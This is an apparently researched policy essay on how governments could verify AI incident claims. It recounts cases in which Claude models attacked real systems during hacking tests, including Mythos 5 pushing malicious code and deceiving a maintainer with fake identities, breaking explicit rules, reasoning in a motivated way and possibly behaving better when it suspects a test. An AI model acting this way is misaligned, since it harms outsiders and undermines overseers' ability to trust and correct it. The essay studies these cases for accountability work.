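Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found three incidents the next day. In each, its model Claude was doing a hacking exercise built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access, and it attacked real systems. Anthropic reported on July 30 that it had reached two of the three affected organizations and that neither had noticed. Hugging Face had detected the attack on it within days, but these two organizations could not have raised an alarm or asked for a verifier because they did not know they had been attacked.

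*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, corrected Anthropic's July report, which had undercounted the incidents. The July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing for an outside investigator improved Anthropic's own search before METR had examined anything.

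Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cybersecurity tests, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It reported finding no other case as serious. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But Claude was reviewing Claude's own transcripts, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of its new AI monitors would have missed the most serious of the four incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository.

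Anthropic also withdrew its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. It then reran the models from points within the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 usually went on attacking even when given clearer signs that its surroundings were real. By September Anthropic had concluded that its models had been reckless and had misread considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

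Anthropic made that mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and correcting it took six weeks. A verifier who has to answer an emergency claim within days could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but it could run these experiments because it still had the models. The team at OpenAI could not run such experiments on the main model it was investigating.

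### What Anthropic promised METR

At the end of August, Anthropic was already planning an independent review by METR, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The September assessment announced a signed agreement that let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. These terms are much better than OpenAI's on time and scope. Anthropic's summary of the agreement did not cover what METR could publish or what Anthropic could redact.

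Anthropic then announced a wider arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). It said that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued that such an arrangement could not work, because METR lacked independence and staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges quoted METR's own statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges wrote that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

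The social ties are a reason for caution, but they have not kept METR from publishing unwelcome findings. METR says that in March one of its employees reported several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic later gave METR more access. Money may also become less of a constraint, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain publicly but could not require Anthropic to share transcripts.

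METR's terms have varied a good deal from one investigation to the next.

| Investigation | What METR could examine | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, August | About 1,300 transcripts, over six days | Could redact non-public information |
| Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research, November | Extensive non-public evidence | Could redact non-public information, and removed much of it |
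| Anthropic's four incidents, agreed in September | Transcripts and staff, for at least eight weeks | Not stated in Anthropic's summary |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from a report Anthropic had written, and Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and state which important evidence it could not discuss.

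Deeper access may therefore leave readers with less to check, because an investigator who sees more secrets has to leave more of them out. Readers must trust its judgment, much as they would have to trust an official body that relied on classified evidence. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second investigator with the same access might have read it differently. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. But if Anthropic chooses every evaluator, they all depend on it for access.

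Developers have reason to limit how many outsiders see their secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

METR does not appear to have published its findings on Anthropic's four incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on November 4. On December 5 METR's front page featured its reports on the Hugging Face intrusion and on the pace of Anthropic's research, but nothing on these four incidents. The two sides may have extended the investigation, or Anthropic may be reviewing a draft. For now, the public has to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account of the incidents. A separate incident involving Claude Mythos 5 came to light in August through the UK AI Security Institute, which was running the test.

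## The UK AI Security Institute incident: two investigations of one model's behaviour

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the British government, was testing how well AI agents could hack into simulated networks. Some of the agents targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI and Anthropic each analyzed the behavior of the model mainly responsible, Claude Mythos 5, and published their findings on October 23. AISI was the official verifier, but it had also designed the test, so it was investigating itself as well as the model.

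### The test and its designers

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

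On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within about an hour. But the behavior had begun on July 25, and AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked.

AISI's choices had made the attack possible. It had connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions also put the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 broke an explicit rule by trying the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these faulty instructions.

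In its August report, AISI conceded that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour and that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It also argued that the faulty instructions did not fully explain what happened, because agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. It described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and said that it existed to uncover this kind of behaviour. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote more bluntly that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

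Both descriptions are defensible, but AISI had an obvious interest in the first. Blaming the model would make AISI appear to have found a new danger rather than to have run a careless test.

AISI also decided how to respond. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, scanned about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behavior. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had resumed most of its testing by October 1, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the changes and provided some outside expertise, but it is part of the same government as AISI.

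### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and said they were simulated. Clearer information might have prevented the attack if this was an honest mistake, but the problem is harder to fix if the model would have attacked anyway. AISI could not say in August how far the model had believed it was in a test. Reading the transcript was not enough to establish this, because a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its behavior. Anthropic had already withdrawn an explanation that relied too heavily on Claude's own statements.

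Both organizations therefore replayed the worst run without a real internet connection, changed what the model had seen or written, and watched what it did next.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the incident | Mainly the worst run | The worst run and the eight other Mythos 5 runs with out-of-scope actions |
| Starting point of the replays | Mainly just before the model submitted the malicious code | Early, midway and late in the run |
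| What the researchers changed | The model's summary of its work so far | The model's earlier reasoning, or evidence about the developers |
| Other tests | Direct questions to the model and 100 invented scenarios | The same replays with newer models |
| Suggested explanation | Motivated reasoning | Momentum |

AISI's findings are in Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of the 25 replays that included all 16 statements.

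They then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays. AISI was rightly concerned by this. But the model stopped in the other 22 after one plain instruction, when 16 pieces of evidence had not stopped it before. AISI's original test contained no such instruction, so the result suggests that better instructions might have prevented much of the harm AISI risked, although a warning in a summary may not work exactly like one given at the start.

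The researchers also questioned the model directly. With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it attacked anyway when they let it continue. Six of the seven models compared often did the same. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

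Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date being 2026 as evidence, although it really was 2026. It gave bad arguments more often than the other models, and all of those the researchers found supported continuing the attack. They called this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model seemed to favor whatever conclusion let it finish the task. The one-sidedness is good evidence for this, since carelessness alone should sometimes have produced mistakes in the other direction.

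But AISI was judging whether a person, or at least a model, could reasonably mistake a stranger for part of AISI's own test. One argument it rejected was that a genuine exercise would never send players to attack an outsider. AISI called this circular because it assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. That is correct, but it was not absurd for the model to assume that the designers had kept strangers out of reach. If the mistake was understandable, more of the blame falls on AISI, so somebody else should have judged the arguments.

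Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the main results. When Anthropic restarted the worst run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time. That rate fell to 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when the transcript showed that the developers were real.

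The late replays agree well with AISI's. If Mythos 5 had a 5 percent chance of stopping each time, 25 attacks in a row would still happen about 28 percent of the time. The early replays also show that the attack was much easier to prevent before it started, which AISI's main experiment could not show.

Anthropic suggested that the model had built up "momentum". This is plausible, but the reported comparison changed both the timing and the content of the edit. The early edit put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, while the late edit supplied evidence that the developers were real. A model may respond more to its own apparent reasoning than to evidence it is shown, whatever the timing. AISI found that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, which fits either explanation. Momentum and motivated reasoning could also both have contributed.

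The two organizations differed on how much the test itself explained the model's behaviour. Anthropic considered the model's overreach somewhat less serious than in one of its own earlier incidents, partly because AISI's mistake had made success by permitted means "very difficult, if not impossible". AISI had stressed that the mistake was not a full explanation. Each was right that the other shared the blame. Anthropic still called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen Claude manipulate real people in this way.

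### Why did newer models attack less?

AISI also tested eight models in 100 invented hacking exercises with a simulated internet. It counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
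| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's replays showed a similar improvement. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time.

XenoSpectrum reported that the organizations disagreed about why the newer models behaved well. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developer intends, may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test, in which case they might be no safer in ordinary use.

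AISI's own report confirms this account of its position. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of being in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they could not confidently attribute the decline to better alignment. That leaves room for training to have made some difference, and Anthropic, as XenoSpectrum describes its position, did not say that training explained the whole decline. The two positions differ in emphasis but do not contradict each other. Anthropic's emphasis would also help it sell the newer models.

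If Mythos 5.1 was no better trained than Mythos 5 and held back from attacking only when it suspected a test, it would have attacked in about 60 percent of the runs in which it suspected nothing. In AISI's figures it attacked in only 0.3 percent of all runs, so by a rough calculation it would have had to suspect a test in more than 99 percent of them. This is possible, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has, but it seems more likely that something else improved too.

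The size of the improvement is uncertain. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs in a separate Anthropic simulation, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. That is a real improvement, but far smaller than the one AISI found. Anthropic cautioned that its simulation did not predict real-world behavior, and the gap between its 30 percent and AISI's 0.3 percent is a good reason to be equally cautious about AISI's result.

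Low scores can mislead in other ways. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but its reasoning for holding back mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. GPT-6 Astra's score may be too high, because it stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and a model may attack more freely if it thinks nobody real is involved. But a model may hold back if it thinks somebody is testing its conduct.

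There is no good figure for how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. In November, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic had offered little or no estimate of this effect for its latest model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had reported that such awareness shaped a choice in 43 percent of the model's audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Measuring the effect will therefore become more important with newer models.

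### How independent were the two investigations?

In its blog post of October 23, AISI (2026) wrote that Anthropic had analyzed the incident independently. The two organizations ran their own experiments and wrote their own reports, but Järviniemi and colleagues disclosed that they had worked closely with Anthropic and that the two groups had shared and discussed their findings. A few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts.

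Because the two organizations published together, neither could present its version first. But readers cannot tell what each would have concluded without hearing from the other. Both found that Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine runs, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both counts came from AISI's records.

The two investigations also used overlapping tools. AISI simulated the internet with its own version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic published in 2025, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results. Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate the responses in its longer replays. Claude models therefore helped evaluate Claude models in both investigations, which made common-cause error possible. AISI at least had a comparison, because it used the same method on OpenAI's models.

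Anthropic also had a stake in the result. It first responded by calling for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely (Axios, 2026, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). That was reasonable, but it also directed attention to the tester. AISI depends on developers for early access to their models. In September, Anthropic reportedly left it out of the tests before Mythos 5.1's release (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

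Each report included findings that reflected badly on its publisher. Anthropic described its own model's behavior as severely dishonest, and AISI admitted serious mistakes. The second investigation was most useful where it differed from the first. Anthropic's early replays showed when a warning might have worked, and AISI's caution about test awareness made the newer models' results less reassuring.

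### What an outsider could add

AISI said in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. In October, it said it was sharing transcripts and access for such a review. METR was not involved in the test, but it has its own agreement with Anthropic for access to other incidents.

An outside investigator could give the model the same warning early and late, to separate the effect of timing from that of wording. They could compare runs with faulty instructions to otherwise identical runs with correct ones, to estimate how much AISI's mistake contributed. They could also ask security specialists who did not know what had happened to read the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and judge whether the maintainer looked like part of the exercise. If the specialists often got this wrong, AISI's list of bad arguments would need review.

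They should also repeat some of the classification with another company's model and have people check a random sample. To test AISI's theory that training had rewarded convenient conclusions, they would need information about Anthropic's training process, which AISI did not have.

Transcripts can show what Mythos 5 did with an internet connection, but an investigator would need internal messages and staff interviews to learn who at AISI approved the connection, whether anyone objected, and why nobody reconsidered it sooner. The October report was explicitly limited to the model's alignment, and AISI itself provided the accounts of its security decisions in August and on October 1.

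They would also want GitHub's records of the agents' activity, because those records did not come from AISI. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the material the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. Removing malicious code was responsible, but it also meant that AISI, a party to the incident, helped remove public evidence of it. An outside investigator should have received a complete copy of the material first.

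## Ways to combine a lead body with independent checks

Someone with legal authority has to preserve the evidence for an emergency claim, but others can also have a say in what it means. A country can combine an official lead body with outside checks in at least four ways, and can use several at once.

### A lead investigator with appended dissent

AI emergency claims could be checked the way air crashes are investigated under Annex 13, by a lead body working with other participants. A law would name the lead body before any emergency and give it power to demand logs and question staff. When someone made an emergency claim, the lead body would admit participants such as the developer, the victim, a foreign AI institute and a university laboratory. They would see the evidence and comment on a draft report, perhaps within 12 hours instead of Annex 13's 60 days. The lead body would then change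 the report or print each objection with an answer beside it.

The lead can block the process by not finishing its report, as happened for years after the crash of EgyptAir Flight 804. Participants should be free to publish on a fixed date, whether or not the lead is ready. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggested something similar for a UN panel that did not yet exist. Expert working groups would publish preliminary drafts as soon as the groups had approved them, and a separate advisory council could annotate the annual report.

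A party that captured the lead body would control the official finding and much of the evidence behind it. Participants could expose the capture but not overrule the finding. If findings conflict, the lead body's finding stands and the government acts on it, so the law should specify what effect a dissent has. For example, objections from any two participants could require the legislature to vote again within a week.

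### An evidence pool with separate analyses

Nuclear-test monitors already have a network that collects their data, but for AI, a law would first have to require the developer, the victim and any cloud company involved to keep their records. A custodian, such as a court, would copy the records and publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Each verifier would write down its questions and methods, analyze the copies without consulting the others, and give the custodian a sealed finding. The custodian would publish all the findings together.

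Developers will worry about their secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also mentions software from OpenMined that keeps a developer's model hidden from outside testers and their tests hidden from the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried the software, but only on small systems outside normal production.

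Anyone who holds important records can block the verifiers' work by losing or withholding them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count a company's unjustified refusal against it, which is called drawing an adverse inference. In an emergency, the same rule should apply to the claimant. If a government says its proof is too secret for any verifier to see, the verifiers should treat its claim as less likely to be true.

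The easiest way to manipulate this arrangement is to falsify a log before it goes into the pool. Verifiers can reduce this risk by drawing their own random samples from the raw records. When their findings conflict, they can trace the difference to a particular choice in the analysis, since they all started with the same files. But the pool does not produce an official answer, so a government can act on whichever finding it likes unless the law adds a lead body or a voting rule.

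### A joint statement of facts, then separate interpretations

Here the verifiers first write three lists together: facts they all accept, facts they dispute, and questions nobody has checked. Each then publishes its own view of what the facts mean. AISI and Anthropic could have done this in October. Both counted nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test, and both knew about the faulty instructions. They could have recorded these facts in a joint statement, then argued separately about how much the instructions mattered.

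If the statement needs everyone's consent, one participant can delay it by refusing to accept an obvious fact. It is better to publish a fact that all but one participant accept and name the objector. Capture would show up in the wording, since "the agent reached an outside server" and "the agent escaped" may describe the same log entry. It could also show up in what is left out, so any participant should be able to add to the list of unchecked questions without the others' permission.

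When findings conflict, readers can see whether the verifiers disagree about what happened or about what it means. This should also reduce the effect of false balance, because a journalist who quotes a lone dissenter can also quote what the dissenter accepts. The disadvantage is that verifiers may spend hours negotiating wording that doesn't affect anyone's decision.

### Powers that lapse without enough confirmations

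A legislature could grant limited powers at once and have them expire after 72 hours unless, say, two of three named verifiers confirm the claim. Powers that are harder to undo could require confirmation from all three. The government would have to put the claim in writing at the start, so that it could not replace a failing claim with a vaguer one.

A verifier who has not finished by the deadline counts as a no. As an invented example, suppose each of the three has a 30 percent chance of not finishing and is otherwise right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. If two must confirm, the powers lapse in 31 percent of real emergencies, compared with 2.8 percent when everyone finishes. Unfinished checks also reduce the share of false claims that pass, but only from 2.8 to 1.4 percent. A developer could therefore end the powers by answering questions slowly. The law could allow one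 short extension if the verifiers say they lacked evidence, but only for mild measures such as pausing one model.

The government could capture the vote by choosing the voters, so the law should name them beforehand and forbid changes during an emergency.

Voting gives a result even when findings conflict, but the result can depend on whether verifiers vote on each part of a claim or on the whole. Suppose the claim is that a model escaped its developer's control and caused a power cut. One verifier accepts both parts, another accepts only the escape, and the third accepts only that the model caused the power cut. Two out of three accept each part, but only one accepts the whole claim. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The emergency powers continue if the law counts votes on each part and lapse if it counts votes on the whole claim. Voting on the whole claim is safer for anything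 as drastic as closing data centers.

### An invented 72-hour emergency

The following case is invented. At noon on a Monday, a government announces that an AI model has escaped from its developer, copied itself to servers abroad and stopped payments at the country's largest bank. It asks parliament to give it, within 72 hours, the power to close data centers and run the developer for 90 days. The claim is partly true. An AI agent did get out of its test environment and break into the bank, but it was using the developer's hosted model and never copied itself. The payments stopped because of a faulty software update.

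After six hours, the developer has found the agent's traffic to a rented server and closed the agent's account. Nobody outside the company has read a transcript, so both the government's story and a flat denial are plausible. By 24 hours, a copy of the server's disk is available. It contains stolen bank passwords but no model weights, and the agent has done nothing since it lost its account. By 72 hours, anyone with the bank's records can see that payments began to fail 50 minutes before the agent first logged in.

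The single body in this case has full legal powers but reports to the ministry that made the claim. The unconnected verifiers are the bank's security firm, a university laboratory and a foreign AI institute. In the combined design, a lead body runs a shared pool of evidence, which it, the laboratory and the institute each analyze. They issue a joint statement after 24 hours, and parliament has agreed that the wider powers will take effect only if two of them confirm the whole claim.

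| Time | Single official body | Unconnected verifiers | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Reads the developer's logs and reports an escape | The firm sees a break-in; the others have only news reports | The lead orders the developer, bank and cloud company to preserve their records, and pauses the model |
| 24 hours | Learns that the server held no weights but tells only the ministry | The firm finds the faulty update; the laboratory gets a public version of the model to leave a test environment | The verifiers agree that an agent broke in, and list the cause of the outage as unchecked |
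| 72 hours | Confirms the whole claim | Publish findings on different questions | Confirm the break-in but not the whole claim, so the government does not get the wider powers |
| Main risk | False confirmation | Either error, depending on whom parliament believes | False dismissal, if the pool lacks important evidence |

The single body reaches the wrong conclusion because the ministry has already explained the outage, so nobody at the body thinks to ask the bank about updates. If the body had approved the model a month earlier, it might have made the opposite mistake of playing down a real break-in. The unconnected verifiers find the update, but the government can quote the laboratory, which showed that such an escape was possible, and the developer can quote the firm, which showed that AI had not stopped the payments. The foreign institute asks the developer for logs and gets no reply.

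The combined design does best mainly because the list of unchecked questions leads someone to check the bank's records. But this case is invented, and an invented case can favor any arrangement. If the model really had copied itself by a route that nobody logged, the single body would have been right by luck. All the verifiers using the pool would have missed it, and parliament would have withheld the powers while the copy was still running.

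### What coordination costs

The scenario assumes that several qualified teams are free on a Monday afternoon. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all turned to METR after their incidents. Between September and early November METR also published an evaluation of an unreleased Claude model, Senate testimony, a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring and two reviews of Anthropic's risk report. The team of three that investigated OpenAI was less mixed than it looked, because its Redwood researcher was working under contract to METR, as Wijk and colleagues explain. A government that wants three separate teams may find that they all rely on the same few people.

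Computing is expensive but easier to buy. The investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model access for three people over six days, or roughly $22,000 per investigator per day on site. Three teams doing the same work separately would use about $1.2 million worth. They could save some of this by sharing prepared data. For example, OpenAI's transcripts did not record when each action took place, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Another team could reuse the method in minutes, but it would also repeat any mistakes in it, so it should test the method on actions it chooses itself.

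Each visit to secure premises is also a burden. Wijk and colleagues received their fullest set of transcripts only on their third visit and could not repeat some of their earlier experiments on it. A custodian who assembled the complete records once would spare every team this problem.

Separate investigators also take up the time of people who are busy containing the event. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during what they called "an unusually busy period". Three teams with the same list would hold 27 conversations. In the first few hours, staff should be closing accounts instead of explaining the same log three times, so outsiders should only ask them to preserve evidence. Later, the lead could record one interview with each person and include the other teams' questions. But the teams would then be unable to check whether a person's account changes between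 interviews.

Coordination also causes delay. Allowing 12 hours for comments would use a sixth of a 72-hour deadline, and negotiating a joint statement would take longer. The delay is easier to accept if the government can already take a mild, reversible step, such as pausing the model, while it waits.

### Audits before an emergency

Most of these costs are lower if the outsiders already know the company. Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits at four "AI Assurance Levels". They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

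| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Rough cost | Can they detect deliberate deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, plus limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | No |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Key systems, sample logs, internal documents and staff | $1 million or more | Not if it is sophisticated |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Mostly |
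| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Yes, except by entirely new techniques |

AAL-4 would require several independently selected audit teams with "no shared dependencies", while auditors at AAL-3 still have to assume that at least one of them is honest and competent. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

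Even an AAL-1 audit takes far longer than 72 hours, so a new audit is no use in an emergency. An AAL-3 auditor would already have access when somebody made the claim and could start checking the same day. But an auditor who had just vouched for a company's controls should only help others find and understand the evidence, and leave them to judge the claim.

Critics of AI audits worry most about who pays for them. *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, a forum post by someone who works in certification, warns that audited companies usually choose and pay the auditor and can decline to renew the contract. It attributes the failure of credit-rating agencies before 2008 to the same incentives. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led audits lack credibility and that outside audits need credible standards.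 Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* says that overlapping audits are more likely to catch risks, but that audits can create false confidence.

Brundage and colleagues largely accept the objection about money, and wanted progress by the end of 2026 toward payment models that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit. They also proposed an official body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that inspects American accounting firms. Brundage's coauthors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that could expect work from such a system, so the cost estimates deserve close scrutiny, though few other people would know enough to make them.

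### Root causes and escalation

METR's proposal, published a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, covers what to do after an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to lead or closely review investigations into why a model misbehaved. These outsiders would run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. In more thorough investigations, they might also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behavior disappeared. The day after publishing the proposal, METR agreed to terms with OpenAI that gave it much less access.

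A full investigation could take weeks or months, but METR says narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. This division suits emergency claims because Parliament needs to know within 72 hours whether a model is on an outside server, but can wait longer to learn which part of the training made the model try to get there.

METR's critics mostly think companies should have less say. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted the kind of access the NTSB has, and suggested a law requiring companies to submit to an investigation once an incident reached a set severity. The demand is sensible, but someone must first decide which incidents qualify. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Investigating each one for months would keep the available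 experts busy for years.

Gomez and colleagues offer a way to choose, using criteria that sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that warrant an alert to other countries, and those that need no international response. Of their ten test cases, five went into the first group, two into the second and three into the third. Three kinds of event go into the first group even if nobody has confirmed any harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even one case of smallpox.

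In the invented scenario, the alleged escape would have qualified for international coordination on the first day, although most of the government's claim was wrong. This is acceptable as long as escalation means only that more people start looking into the claim. A government could easily present the escalation as confirmation, so the notice should say that nobody has verified the claim.

The criteria also produce some odd results. A test case in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy led only to an alert, and the criteria excluded another in which someone had failed to pass on a credible warning. Gomez and colleagues point out that no threshold works if nobody holds the data it requires. They praise the measurable thresholds in EU rules for financial firms, such as a disruption lasting more than 24 hours. That threshold would be too slow as the only trigger for a 72-hour procedure.

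### Who chooses the verifiers?

Any of these arrangements can fail if an interested party picks the verifiers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that both companies were calling for outside tests while developing their own audit systems and selecting the evaluators. Critics told IBTimes UK that the companies were quietly shaping who would police them. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favors regulation modeled on the FAA's, with mandatory testing and the power to block a model's release.

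An agency like that would take the choice of verifier away from developers and give it to the government, which may be the party making the emergency claim. Drawing verifiers by lot from an accredited list would be fairer. The organizers would first remove anyone with a stake in the result, although this could leave very few names. Brundage and colleagues recommend using standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and publicly registering an evaluation's methods before it begins. Registration would also help deter a party from shopping among AI analysts, because outsiders could see how many analyses it had ordered and how many it had published.

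A developer can also shop for verifiers by leaving one out. In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, about a month after AISI described the previous model's attacks on real people. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute and that only American vetting organizations had received the model.

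The timing looks bad but may have an innocent explanation. Jones reports that the US government had temporarily banned exports of the earlier generation of the model that summer. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organizations and that it was working with the government to expand access. But limits on who could use the model don't explain why an allied government's testers could not examine it before release, and Jones quotes no reason from Anthropic for leaving AISI out. AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model at about the same time, so American companies were not avoiding it in general.

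The British government replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, and by October AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 for its own investigation. The harm was probably small, but any institute that publishes an unwelcome report now has to consider that the developer might skip it next time.

### The UN's AI panel

An international body might be harder for one company or country to choose or avoid. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not investigate incidents, but the dispute over its independence shows some of the problems an international verifier would face. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would provide "rigorous, independent scientific insight", Euronews (2026) reported in February. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists 40 people with backgrounds in universities, companies, civil society and government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance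 Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended that the main committee exclude anyone with direct ties to industry or government, and that each working group have at most three experts with industry ties.

In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts". That could mean anything from a grant a member had openly declared to a stake in one of the companies, and neither would prove that a donor had changed a finding.

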